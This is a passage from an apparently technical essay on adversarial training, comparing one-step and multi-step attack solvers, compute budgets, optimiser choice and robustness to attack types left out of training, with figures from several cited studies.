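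For a smaller network, a good one-step method may defend almost as well as multi-step training. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* reports that its one-step method reached 50.4% accuracy on ResNet-18 under a strong attack, compared with 50.5% for multi-step training. The one-step method needed a safeguard against collapse. Without it, about half of the runs failed.

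### When the solver decides what is affordable

The strongest argument for better solvers is that faster attacks leave more computation for everything else. Ten-step PGD training takes 11 pairs of passes per image and one-step training takes two, so one-step training could process 5.5 times as many images with the same computation. In experiments by Wu and colleagues, training for three times as long added 1.2 points. At that rate, 5.5 times as many images would add about 2 points. This would more than offset the tiny loss on ResNet-18, but not the 3.6-point loss on WideResNet-34. The estimate is rough because it combines results from different networks.

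Wang and colleagues needed such savings for their billion-image run. They estimate that full-size images and strong attacks throughout would have taken about 20 times as much computation as they used, and more than 300 times as much as the previous best classifier took. Most of the saving came from smaller images. Their largest run used two attack steps in the first stage instead of three, which reduced the number of passes by only a quarter.

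A solver can also matter when the defender's optimisation fails. The vision transformer from Wu and colleagues reached only 75.1% accuracy on clean images when trained with SGD. Training it with Lion, an optimiser that takes steps based on the signs of averaged gradients, raised clean accuracy to 94.4%, with 71.3% robust accuracy. The same switch raised a WideResNet's robust accuracy only from 67.3% to 67.4%. Developers who move to a new architecture should therefore check the optimiser before blaming the data.

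A better solver could help most by reducing the error from attacks omitted from training, which more data and larger networks do not remove. The billion-weight network from Wang and colleagues was trained only against max-norm attacks, and its robust accuracy was 71.0% under those attacks but 46.7% under $\ell_1$ attacks. An earlier, much smaller classifier had 59.4% and 33.8%. Scaling improved both results, but the gap shrank only from 25.6 points to 24.3.

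Changing the attack class had a far greater effect in Croce and Hein's CIFAR-10 experiments. Union accuracy was 6.3% after max-norm training and 42.4% after E-AT, which took almost the same time per epoch. A method that needs little computation for each additional attack type can therefore improve a defence much more than one that finds slightly better attacks of the same type.

Compute limits a defence more when a single attack takes thousands of passes through the network, as a search for text suffixes does, or when the attacker has to be trained. In the nine-round Go defence, an attacker that needed less compute would have allowed more rounds and more varied attacks, but nobody knows how many a robust Go program would need.
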